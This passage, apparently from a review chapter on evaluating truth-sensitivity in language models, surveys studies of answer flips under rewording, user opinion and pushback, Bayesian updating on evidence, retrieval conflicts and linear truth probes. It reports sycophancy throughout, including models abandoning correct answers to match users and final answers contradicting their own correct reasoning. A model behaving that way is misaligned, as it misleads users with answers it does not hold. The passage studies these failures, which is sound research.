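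The models' written reasoning suggests that they applied a remembered rule instead. Zheng and colleagues had another model summarise 1,741 pieces of reasoning, and 47% of them mentioned Moore's paradox by name. When the question gave no background, 70% rejected the sentence by citing the paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what Robin could properly say. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule in every reply and rejected the sentence on that basis in about half of them, although the background made the sentence reasonable. The researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but here it is consistent with the mismatch between speaking and listening.

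All of these questions are about what Robin is allowed to say, so they don't test whether the models' own claims follow their beliefs. A model can know the rule about assertion and still describe, in confident detail, an institute that doesn't exist.

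## Whether answers hold when only the framing changes

A truth-sensitive model changes its claim when the facts or evidence change, and only then. Researchers test whether it changes at other times by repeating a question after altering something that carries no information about the answer. Suppose a model has said that a museum opens at ten. None of the changes below should alter that answer.

| Change | Example | What should happen |
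|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "When does it open?" becomes "What is the opening time?" | Same answer |
| Negation or another logical equivalent | "Does it open before ten?" becomes "Does it open at ten or later?" | "No" becomes "yes" |
| The user's opinion | "I think it opens at nine." | Same answer |
| A role | "I'm a professor," or "You are a cheerful tour guide." | Same answer |
| Bare disagreement | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Same answer |

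The principle that answers should hold when only the framing changes is weakest when the prompt includes someone's opinion, since people who volunteer an answer are often right. Asking the model to play a role, as MASK's role-play prompts do, can also turn its answer into acting, so a false answer may not be a claim at all.

### Counting flips

The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's answer changes when only the wording does.

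| Model | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Accuracy of claims, each wording | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 0% |
| E | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 30% |

The models are equally accurate with either wording, but E's answer depends on the wording in 30 cases. The flip rate alone is also ambiguous, because a third model might flip on 30 questions but lose only 5 right answers and correct 25 wrong ones, which would raise its accuracy to 90%. Researchers therefore need separate flip rates for questions the model first answered correctly and questions it got wrong. E changes 15 of its 70 right answers (21%) and 15 of its 30 wrong ones (50%).

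Some answers flip by chance. If a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two independent samples will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even when the wording is identical. Always taking the most likely token removes this noise but can hide a real effect. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that a model that gives in to a user on 20% of samples would then appear never to give in, so they drew 20 samples per question.

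Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a control instead. They replayed a question, an answer and one line of pushback to eleven frontier models, then replayed the same conversation without the pushback. They measured how often the models changed their answers in each case and subtracted the second rate from the first. The control matters because, on long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in as many as 26% of replays without pushback.

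### Paraphrase and negation

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and automatic filters removed any paraphrases that stayed too close to the original wording or changed its meaning. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that 92 to 98% of them had exactly the same meaning. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so the wording was the main remaining reason for an answer to change.

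Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. For example, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, whether the researchers used the original wording or the most common result. The two differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, as they do for model E.

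Two small models with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-3 1.7B were both right about 1% of the time. Qwen's results conflicted across wordings for 47% of questions, compared with 4% for Llama. Llama's greater consistency may come from declining to answer rather than from knowing more, since it declined 95% of the questions in a related test on the same benchmark.

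For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues recorded only whether an answer was right, wrong or missing, so two different wrong answers counted as consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instead counts how many different answers a model gives across six wordings of each multiple-choice question. Models gave the same answer to all six wordings for roughly 70 to 85% of questions.

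A paraphrase flip is weak evidence of indifference, because a model whose answer changes with neutral rewording may have no belief for its claim to depart from. (Whether the internal activations also change under rewording is a separate matter.)

Negation is a harder test than paraphrase. Speaker C, who calls everything "true", would pass any paraphrase test but fail a negation test by calling both a statement and its negation true. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measures how far a model's answers about a statement and its complement are from adding up to one. When the models were shown evidence, 215 of 288 pairs from a Qwen model and 210 of 288 from a Llama model were exactly consistent. Even so, the average discrepancy was larger than the effect of paraphrasing for every model tested. Difficulty with the word "not" doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, since explicit negation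 increased it for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma.

Pressure from a user can make a model's answers to opposite phrasings of a question inconsistent. Huang and Zhang asked models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one. Without pressure, the models favoured "yes" or "no" by at most 6.6 points on moral questions. Under pressure, that preference shifted towards "no" more often than towards "yes". A test that uses only one of the two phrasings would count part of that shift as a change of verdict.

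### When the user states an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of free-form task. They linked it to the human preference data used in RLHF, in which people tended to favour answers that matched their own views.

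A much larger recent test covers 14 open models and 42,608 factual questions with short, checkable answers. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked each question alone, then with a correct opinion from the user and with an incorrect one. They worded the opinions in 21 ways, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X". The models replied with a word or phrase and no reasoning. Repeated runs on a sample of questions gave identical answers, so random sampling does not explain the changes in their answers when the framing changed.

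| First answer | User's opinion | Change counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | To a wrong answer | 19.5% |
| Right | Right | To a wrong answer | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Right | To the right answer | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | To the right answer | 9.6% |

These averages give equal weight to nine topics, from sport to science. Models dropped 4.5% of their right answers even when the user agreed, so deference can't explain every loss in the top row.

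The models moved to the user's answer far more readily when it was right, but this may not reflect sensitivity to truth, because the 52.8% and the 19.5% come from different questions. A model tends to answer wrongly when it knows little about a question, and any suggestion might move it then. A fairer comparison would take only the questions a model first got wrong and test whether it adopts a correct suggestion more often than a new incorrect one. None of the four rates measures this.

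The most effective wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" With a wrong X, it cut average accuracy to 28%, 29 points below the level with no opinion. The next strongest, an opinion attributed to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the "we" wording may change the task. Taken literally, the question is about what "we" think, so X is the true answer. Some other changed answers may not be false either. Models were very easy to sway on what sort of creature a water moccasin is, and for questions of this type the "wrong" suggestion was sometimes only a broader or narrower category than the correct answer.

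*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares how much a model agrees under positive and negative pressure. The difference measures the effect of the framing regardless of which side is correct, so the method needs no answer key. Across six models, this effect grew as the wording committed more firmly to a view.

A flip also depends on how strongly the model favoured its first answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure that preference as

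S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

A model flips to the false answer when S is positive before the user gives an opinion (S₀) and negative afterward (Sₜ). Lowering S by 0.5 turns a 60% preference for the truth into 48%, which is a flip, but turns a 95% preference into 92%, which is not. Two models can therefore be equally swayed by users and still have very different flip rates.

Across 56 open models, the flip rate rose from 17% when the user was very unsure of the false answer to 47% when the user was very sure. Describing the user as a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, with no endorsement of an answer, flipped fewer than 1% of answers. This is good evidence that the endorsement caused the flips, not the role.

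A user's opinion might still be a reason to reconsider. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat it as weak evidence and give it too much weight. They told four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A model that seeks approval should follow the user less when the user can't see the answer, but the user's false opinion had about the same effect in both conditions.

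This counts against deliberate flattery, but not against a habit learned in training, which could persist without an audience. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. If they treated the claim only as evidence, it is hard to see why they would give the user's word more weight.

### When the user only disagrees

Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which asking models "Are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In their own tests, naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. A benchmark that mixes objections with and without a named answer therefore measures two effects.

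A model that gives way to a stated opinion does not necessarily give way to a challenge. Huang and Zhang tested both on 240 short moral scenarios and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the models' rankings on the two. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points, while a hedged challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points, respectively.

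Challenging an answer without giving a reason can improve a model's accuracy. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small open models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it abandoned fewer right answers (8.4%) but corrected only 12.3% of the wrong ones, and its accuracy did not improve. The shorter replies would have scored better on a test that counted only abandoned right answers.

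If a is the accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

The challenge raises accuracy when the starting accuracy a is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that limit is 76%, and its starting accuracy was 66%. A model with the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 85% would have lost accuracy because it had more right answers to lose.

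Lee read the first answer as a single letter, before the model had written any reasoning, so the chance to reason might have corrected many of the errors even if the model's answer had not been challenged. A control like Huang and Zhang's would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the challenge.

Huang and Zhang applied their control to arithmetic problems, where a flip can either correct an answer or introduce an error. A single flip rate would count both the same way. Under a hedged challenge, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually redid the calculation first. Haiku 4.5, faced with a contrary opinion, gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

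*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when users repeatedly pushed back on strong reasoning models, the most common failure was that the written reasoning stayed correct while the final answer changed to a wrong one. This is closer to indifference to truth than an ordinary change of mind is, because the answer contradicts what the model has just worked out.

### Indices for rebuttals

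In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) planted an answer in the chat as if the model had given it, then had the user argue for a different one. They defined 14 indices from four answers: the correct one, the planted one, the user's and the model's final choice. Six of the indices require knowing the correct answer.

| Index | Definition |
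|---|---|
| Accepts Wrong Rebuttal | P(S = R, given R ≠ T) |
| Overcomes Wrong Rebuttal | P(S = T, given R ≠ T) |
| Defer-to-Truth | P(S = R, given R = T) |
| Abandon Truth | P(S ≠ T, given F = T) |
| Benefit | (Defer-to-Truth − Abandon Truth + 1) / 2 |
| Selective Deference | (Defer-to-Truth − Accepts Wrong Rebuttal + 1) / 2 |

The other eight metrics do not. The simplest are Stickiness, P(S = F), and Simple Sycophancy, P(S = R), but they don't account for the fact that a model may keep an answer because it is right. The remaining six do so by swapping the planted answer with the user's. Resistance is how often the model keeps x when the user argues for y, and Directional Follows is how often it switches to y. Pairwise Stubbornness is the lower of the two Resistance scores, for x against y and for y against x, and Pairwise Sycophancy is the lower of the two Directional Follows scores. Stubbornness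 and Sycophancy are the averages of these pairwise scores over all the pairs.

A model that believes x will choose x in both orders and score zero on both measures, even if x is false. A high score on either measure means the choice depended on who gave the answer rather than on its content. The scores therefore come close to measuring indifference separately from error.

Dunlap and colleagues tried the indices on 17 configurations of OpenAI models, using two introductory physics problems. One showed a ball swinging on a string, and the task was to identify the path it would take if the string broke. GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 1 for Sycophancy, meaning they adopted the user's answer whatever it was. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting scored 0 for Sycophancy and 0.76 for Stubbornness, and accepted a correct rebuttal 15% of the time. At its highest setting, it accepted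 every correct rebuttal and 13% of the wrong ones.

GPT-5's stubbornness varied by problem. At the lowest setting, it showed none on the other problem, about a basketball rolling down a ramp. Two problems are too few to rank models. The rebuttals also included short explanations, so the models were responding to more than bare disagreement.

### Consistency without truth, and truth without consistency

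On the ball problem, GPT-5 at its lowest setting would have seemed firm if judged only by how often it gave in, but it was defending whatever the researchers had planted. A model trained to repeat one falsehood could also keep its answer through paraphrases, opinions and challenges without drawing on any belief. Negation would expose the model if it merely repeated a phrase, but not if it had learned a consistent set of false answers. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that a model is sensitive to the truth.

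Inconsistency does not prove indifference either. If the evidence available to a model makes "yes" 60% likely, and the model samples its answers in that proportion, two samples will contradict each other 48% of the time, even though its answers depend on the evidence. If better evidence made "yes" 95% likely, they would contradict each other less than 10% of the time. A researcher who does not measure confidence can't tell this model from one that is careless about the truth.

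Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured confidence before applying any pressure. They sampled most of their seven models 100 times on each question and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples giving answer a. H is 0 when every sample agrees, and 1 when two answers each appear half the time. The researchers then had a user suggest a new, incorrect option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10.1% of the time on average when H was 0, and 37.6% of the time when it was higher. For Llama 3.3 70B the gap was wider, 7% against 77%.

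Uncertainty doesn't explain every flip. Huang and Zhang also found that effects were nearly 40 points larger where a model's own answers were divided. But scenarios that the model had answered the same way all 21 times were so common that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Flips on these scenarios are better evidence of indifference, because the model had a stable answer to begin with.

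A low flip rate on confident answers can have an undesirable cause, such as a general resistance to changing answers. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, and these were given on questions the model had first got wrong. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet adopted 98% of them and Opus only 27%. Opus therefore rejected users' suggestions partly because it tended to keep its answers whatever the source.

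## Whether answers change when the evidence changes

Framing tests check only half of truth sensitivity. The other half is whether a model's claim changes when the prompt contains evidence about the fact. The claim should move in the direction the evidence points, and by an amount that fits its strength. If a model has said that a museum opens at ten, and the user pastes in the museum's current notice listing nine, the model should change its answer to nine. An old leaflet listing nine should have much less effect.

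Bayes' rule gives the fitting amount. In its odds form, it is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and is then given evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. The odds should become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the evidence were instead four times as likely if the claim is false, the odds should become 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

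Two models might both start at 50%. The first moves to 55% on the favourable evidence and to 45% on the unfavourable. Both moves are in the right direction but too small, as if the likelihood ratio were 1.2 instead of 4. The second model moves to 80% whichever way the evidence points. It would look perfect if tested only on the favourable evidence, but the gap between its two answers is zero. The gap is 10 points for the first model and would be 60 for a model that followed Bayes' rule.

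This test doesn't require knowing the real answer, because it compares the change in the model's answer with the evidence the model was given. Good evidence sometimes favours a false claim, as when a usually reliable witness is mistaken. A model that raises its confidence in the claim to 80% on such evidence has responded correctly, although it is now further from the truth. For the same reason, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns against treating sensitivity to evidence as factual correctness.

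Researchers still have to decide how strong the evidence is. They can state a source's reliability in the prompt, use a problem with an exact solution, such as coin tosses, or take the likelihoods from the model itself. The simplest designs don't need a number for the strength of the evidence, because they keep the question and swap a document for its opposite, much as the shopping-assistant experiment varied the facts on the product list. Other designs keep the message and change its source, or add persuasive text that the model should ignore. *Task Matters* (2025) gave models distracting passages on questions they were supposed to answer from their own knowledge. Passages that contradicted this knowledge still made the answers worse, though less so when the passages were implausible.

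### The direction and size of an update

Current models usually change their answers in the right direction when the evidence changes. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) added one sentence to everyday scenes to make a conclusion either more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion. The score was half the difference between the probability a model gave the conclusion after the strengthening sentence and after the weakening one. The two models above would score 5 points and 0.

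The average was between 16 and 29 points in all 15 configurations tested, which included versions of GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the score by 2 to 9 points in 13 configurations. Giving hearsay less weight seems reasonable, but it can't explain why this wording also made models move in the wrong direction more often in seven configurations. The data include only the correct direction, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the updates were large enough.

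To judge the size of a model's updates, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the model's own probabilities for every term in Bayes' theorem. One of their items is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The expected update is the logarithm of the ratio between the sentence's probability after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and its probability after the same statement about William Shakespeare. The observed update is how far the sentence shifted the model's log odds of Austen over Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, which the paper calculated over 6,460 cases.

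The correlation between observed and expected updates rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The slope of observed against expected updates was only 0.30 to 0.48, and a correlation can be high even when every update is too small. At the slope for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.46, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move a model from 50% to about 65%. Even in the best model, about a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction.

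The slope was lower when the evidence was improbable as text, so part of the shortfall may come from measuring belief by token probabilities. The models were also much smaller than current ones and had no training beyond text prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games and describes the coefficient as a measure of self-consistency. A model that associated Jane Austen with sea battles could still score well if it always reasoned from that association.

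How much a model should change its estimate also depends on how much evidence it already has. If an unfamiliar coin has landed heads once in two tosses, or 20 times in 40, a reasonable estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. But one more head should raise the estimate to 60% in the first case and only 51% in the second. The estimate after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), assuming all possible biases were considered equally likely at the start.

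Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed nine open models 64 tosses, either as a list or as a summary of the counts, and then 16 new ones. They calculated how many new tosses the old belief was worth:

w = m × a / S.

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate follows the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it follows the new proportion. The correct value of w is 64 for both the list and the summary. The models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as worth 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

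Three of the models could reason before answering. They wrote out the counts as they reasoned, and gave the old tosses a weight of 58 to 67. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both the summary and the list a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73% of the list's weight. Models that answer without reasoning first seem not to keep track of how much evidence lies behind an estimate, so an update of the wrong size may come from the format of the evidence rather than from indifference to it.

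The coin experiment also tests implanted beliefs. Li and colleagues steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards the estimate that a different run of tosses would have produced. The models' answers matched that estimate, but after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the implanted difference remained in one model and at most 24% in the other. When the models had seen real tosses instead of being steered, over 40% of the difference remained.

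### Updates that the model's first view predicts

A Bayesian's probability for a claim should, on average, be the same after the next update as before it. For example, a model that starts at 50% might be equally likely to move to 80% or 20%, which average to 50%. If the average were higher, the model should have started higher. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

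He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to look for entrenchment, the tendency to move further towards whatever one already thinks. They fitted the line

Δb = M × b + constant,

where b is the belief before a step of reasoning and Δb is the change after it. The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, and a positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. No answer key is involved, so the score works even on matters of opinion.

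Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model rated the belief expressed at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 on forecasts, 0.09 on papers and 0.10 on opinions. An M of 0.10 means that if one belief starts 20 points higher than another, it rises about 2 points more at each step. On forecasts, where the outcome was known, a higher M was associated with less accurate probabilities.

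Random errors in rating the first belief can't explain the positive scores. Such errors would push M below zero, because a belief rated too high by chance tends to be rated lower the next time. A change of tone might produce positive scores. If a model opens cautiously and words its conclusion firmly, a rater could record growing confidence even though the underlying belief stayed the same.

The score can miss indifference to truth. A model that never updates its beliefs gets zero, the best possible score, and so does one that adds five points to every belief, because the score depends only on the slope. The experiment also examined how models updated through their own reasoning, not how they responded to outside evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The score is therefore a useful addition to tests that supply evidence, but it can't replace them.

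### When a document contradicts what the model knows

Many chatbots answer from documents retrieved by a search, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If a document states that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, a model that agrees may be following the document against its own belief. A model that disagrees may have noticed the conflict or may have ignored the document. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* that the final answer doesn't show which of these happened.

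When given documents that asserted common misconceptions, the standard method was right only 15% of the time. In a larger test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% of the answers right when given altered documents, such as ones with a name or date swapped. It got 45% right without any documents, so even the altered documents contained useful information, and ignoring them would have been a mistake.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, first asked each question without any context to measure what the models already knew. They then asked it with correct facts from the database Wikidata, and again with the same facts, except that the one leading to the answer was false. On questions the models had answered correctly without context, the false fact cut accuracy to 8% for Qwen3.5-35B and 12% for Llama 3.1 8B.

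Llama usually did not adopt the falsehood, though. It gave a wrong answer in 20% of these cases and declined to answer in most of the others, which is a reasonable response to a conflict. A test that recorded only right answers could not have distinguished declining to answer from accepting the falsehood.

The models could still access much of their knowledge. Pham Van and Tran had them write down what they knew about the facts in the context before answering, and attached a confidence to each note. With these notes, accuracy on the same questions rose to 67% for Qwen and 32% for Llama.

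Whether a model should follow a document depends partly on how often such documents are right. Pham Van and Tran express this for cases where the document and the model disagree:

log odds that the document is right = prior + evidence.

The prior reflects how often documents are right in that setting, compared with the model's own knowledge. The evidence is anything in the particular case that favours one source over the other. The size of the disagreement doesn't help identify the wrong source, because it is the same whichever one is wrong. In tests with Qwen, methods that mostly followed the context scored 64 to 72 on correct contexts and −57 to −74 on false ones, with each wrong answer cancelling a right one. Such a method gains roughly nothing when half of the contexts are false, although it would work well with documents that have been checked.

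### Obedience to the prompt

A model that follows a document may not be expressing a belief. Someone who pastes in a text and asks a question often wants to know what the text says, and a model that repeats it is doing what they asked. Chen and colleagues found some support for this reading. When they told Gemini to override the context if it conflicted with established facts, accuracy on the altered documents rose from 63% to 73.5%. The model was evidently already able to reject more of the false statements than it had.

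Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by asking separately what the document says and what is true, or by asking for a decision that depends on the fact. But a model that accepts whatever a document says will pass both tests if the documents are always good. Such a model is responsive but not truth-sensitive, so the test must include evidence that the model should discount. The table shows the probabilities implied by the definitions for four models that start at 50%. The good source has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the worthless one is right no more often than chance.

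| Model | Good source says "true" | Good source says "false" | Worthless source says "true" | Worthless source says "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-sensitive | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Obedient | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Stubborn | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always moves to 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Testing a model only with a reliable source can't show whether it is sensitive to truth or defers to any source, because in both cases it would accept the source's answer. A user's objection without evidence resembles a worthless source, but it leaves unclear how much the user knows. Stating how accurate the source is removes that doubt.

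Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how models respond to advice, using questions about the latitudes of cities with two possible answers each. After the model answered, they told it which answer another model had chosen and gave that model's accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, and supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far.

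With two options, a Bayesian should give up an answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. When an adviser who was right 70% of the time disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 96%. When the adviser was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the threshold was 77%. More accurate advisers had more influence, so Gemma falls between the first two rows of the table. When Gemma could see its own first answer, the share of answers it changed after opposing advice fell from 85% to 39%.

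Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested a more extreme case of worthless evidence. They added a line to four-option questions saying that a professor, a friend or "my dog" thought the answer was a particular letter. The dog's supposed opinion influenced answers about as much as the friend's, and one piece of Qwen's reasoning included the words "I must trust the Dog's intuition." In small versions of Qwen and Gemma, attributing an answer to the dog raised its log odds by at least 2 on average, enough to take its probability from 25% to about 70%.

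The prompt might seem to imply that this was a special dog, so the researchers also stated a source's accuracy, r. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, the log odds should shift by

ln(3r / (1 − r)).

The shift towards the suggested answer should be zero when the source's accuracy, r, is 25%, which is chance, and negative below that. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer when r was 25%, and even when the source was never right. Raising r from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.9, but it increased by only 1.5 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" also had a small positive effect. These models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

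Larger models have trouble with real sources too. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, then told them that a named news site had given a different one. They compared pairs of trials with the same question and similar claims but sites of different reliability. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in 51 or 52% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The size of the change correlated only weakly with a site's popularity and reliability, and slightly more with popularity. Newer and larger models were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones, but the newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

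Ignorance about the sites explains only part of the failure. When the researchers had models rate each site before updating, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with those of established rating services, and the updates then correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore had some idea of which sites to trust, but seem to have made little use of it until they were asked to rate the sites.

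### Evidence inside the model

A model that simply defers to a source might repeat its answer while the model's internal activations still favour the opposite one. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, looked for this mismatch in Qwen3.5-4B. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates the activations at an intermediate layer into the words they make the model more likely to produce. They then added up the probabilities of words expressing support (such as "correct"), refutation (such as "myth") and hedging (such as "maybe").

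The first experiment, with 20 items of each kind, seemed to show three effects. Words of refutation rose sharply when sources conflicted. Hedging words dominated when a user stated a false belief. The verdict on conflicting sources appeared to fade before the output, as if the model were suppressing it.

None of the three findings held as first stated once the researchers controlled for the wording of the prompts. Most of the surge also appeared when the sources agreed, because a sentence that ends "the claim that … is" is likely to continue with a word like "false" whatever comes before it. True beliefs produced as much hedging as false ones. When the researchers let the model continue writing, it stated its verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it had not been suppressing it.

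One measure did survive, the balance between refutation and support:

B = log₁₀(probability of refutation words) − log₁₀(probability of support words).

B doesn't change when wording raises both probabilities by the same factor. In the layers where the effect was clearest, B was between 1.4 and 1.7 when the sources conflicted, meaning that words of refutation were 25 to 50 times as probable as words of support. When the sources agreed, B was about −1.6. The sign of B correctly identified 18 of the 20 conflicts and 17 of the 20 agreements. B was also slightly higher for users' false beliefs than for their true ones, even though the prompts contained no evidence against the false beliefs.

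The balance changed with the evidence in these tests, but it shifted too far in response to weak sources. In every conflict, an authoritative source asserted a true claim and a weaker source then denied it. The denial should have lowered the model's confidence slightly, but it usually changed the internal verdict to "false", and the model often then called the claim false in its answer. In this small model, then, the internal verdict and the answer agreed, and both followed the last source mentioned. A denial near the end of a prompt may also make "false" more probable even if the model does not compare the sources, which the researchers could test by reversing the order of the sources. They also did not alter any activations, so the balance may accompany the model's verdict without helping to produce it.

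## Reading truth from a model's internal activations

A probe gives researchers an estimate of a model's belief that does not depend on the model's answers. Most truth probes use a truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate. If one direction worked for every subject and phrasing, researchers could fit a probe on settled facts, apply it during a sales conversation, and check whether the assistant's claims track the probe's reading. But if the direction varies between kinds of statement, the reading in the sales conversation could be meaningless, and a mismatch between it and a claim would not be evidence of indifference.

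### Building a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the usual method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They give each statement to a model, in most of their tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and record the activations at the final full stop. Models of this type process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the full stop is the first point at which the whole statement is available. The model has 32 layers, and at each layer the activations for a statement form a list h of 4,096 numbers.

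The researchers subtract the average list μ, so that the probe works on how a statement differs from a typical one. They then give each of the 4,096 numbers a weight and calculate

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · (h − μ) multiplies each number in h − μ by its weight and adds the results. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability, p. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for statements labelled true and low for those labelled false. The trained list of weights, w, is the truth direction.

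Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 of the statements and kept 478 for testing. This is the easiest kind of test for a probe, because every statement links a city to a country in the same words. Harder tests apply the same weights to a new topic, such as the meanings of Spanish words, or to a new form, such as sentences containing "not" or "and". The usual score is AUROC. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the statements well but gets the labels backwards.

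A high score can also have causes unrelated to what the model encodes. A flexible enough classifier might find a pattern in any set of numbers, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the real model. The wording of a statement can also reveal whether it is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers that saw only short runs of letters and words. On most sets of statements they did little better than guessing, but on two sets that compare the sizes of numbers they were 97 to 99% accurate. High probe accuracy within those two sets is therefore very weak evidence that the model encodes truth.

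### The first truth probes

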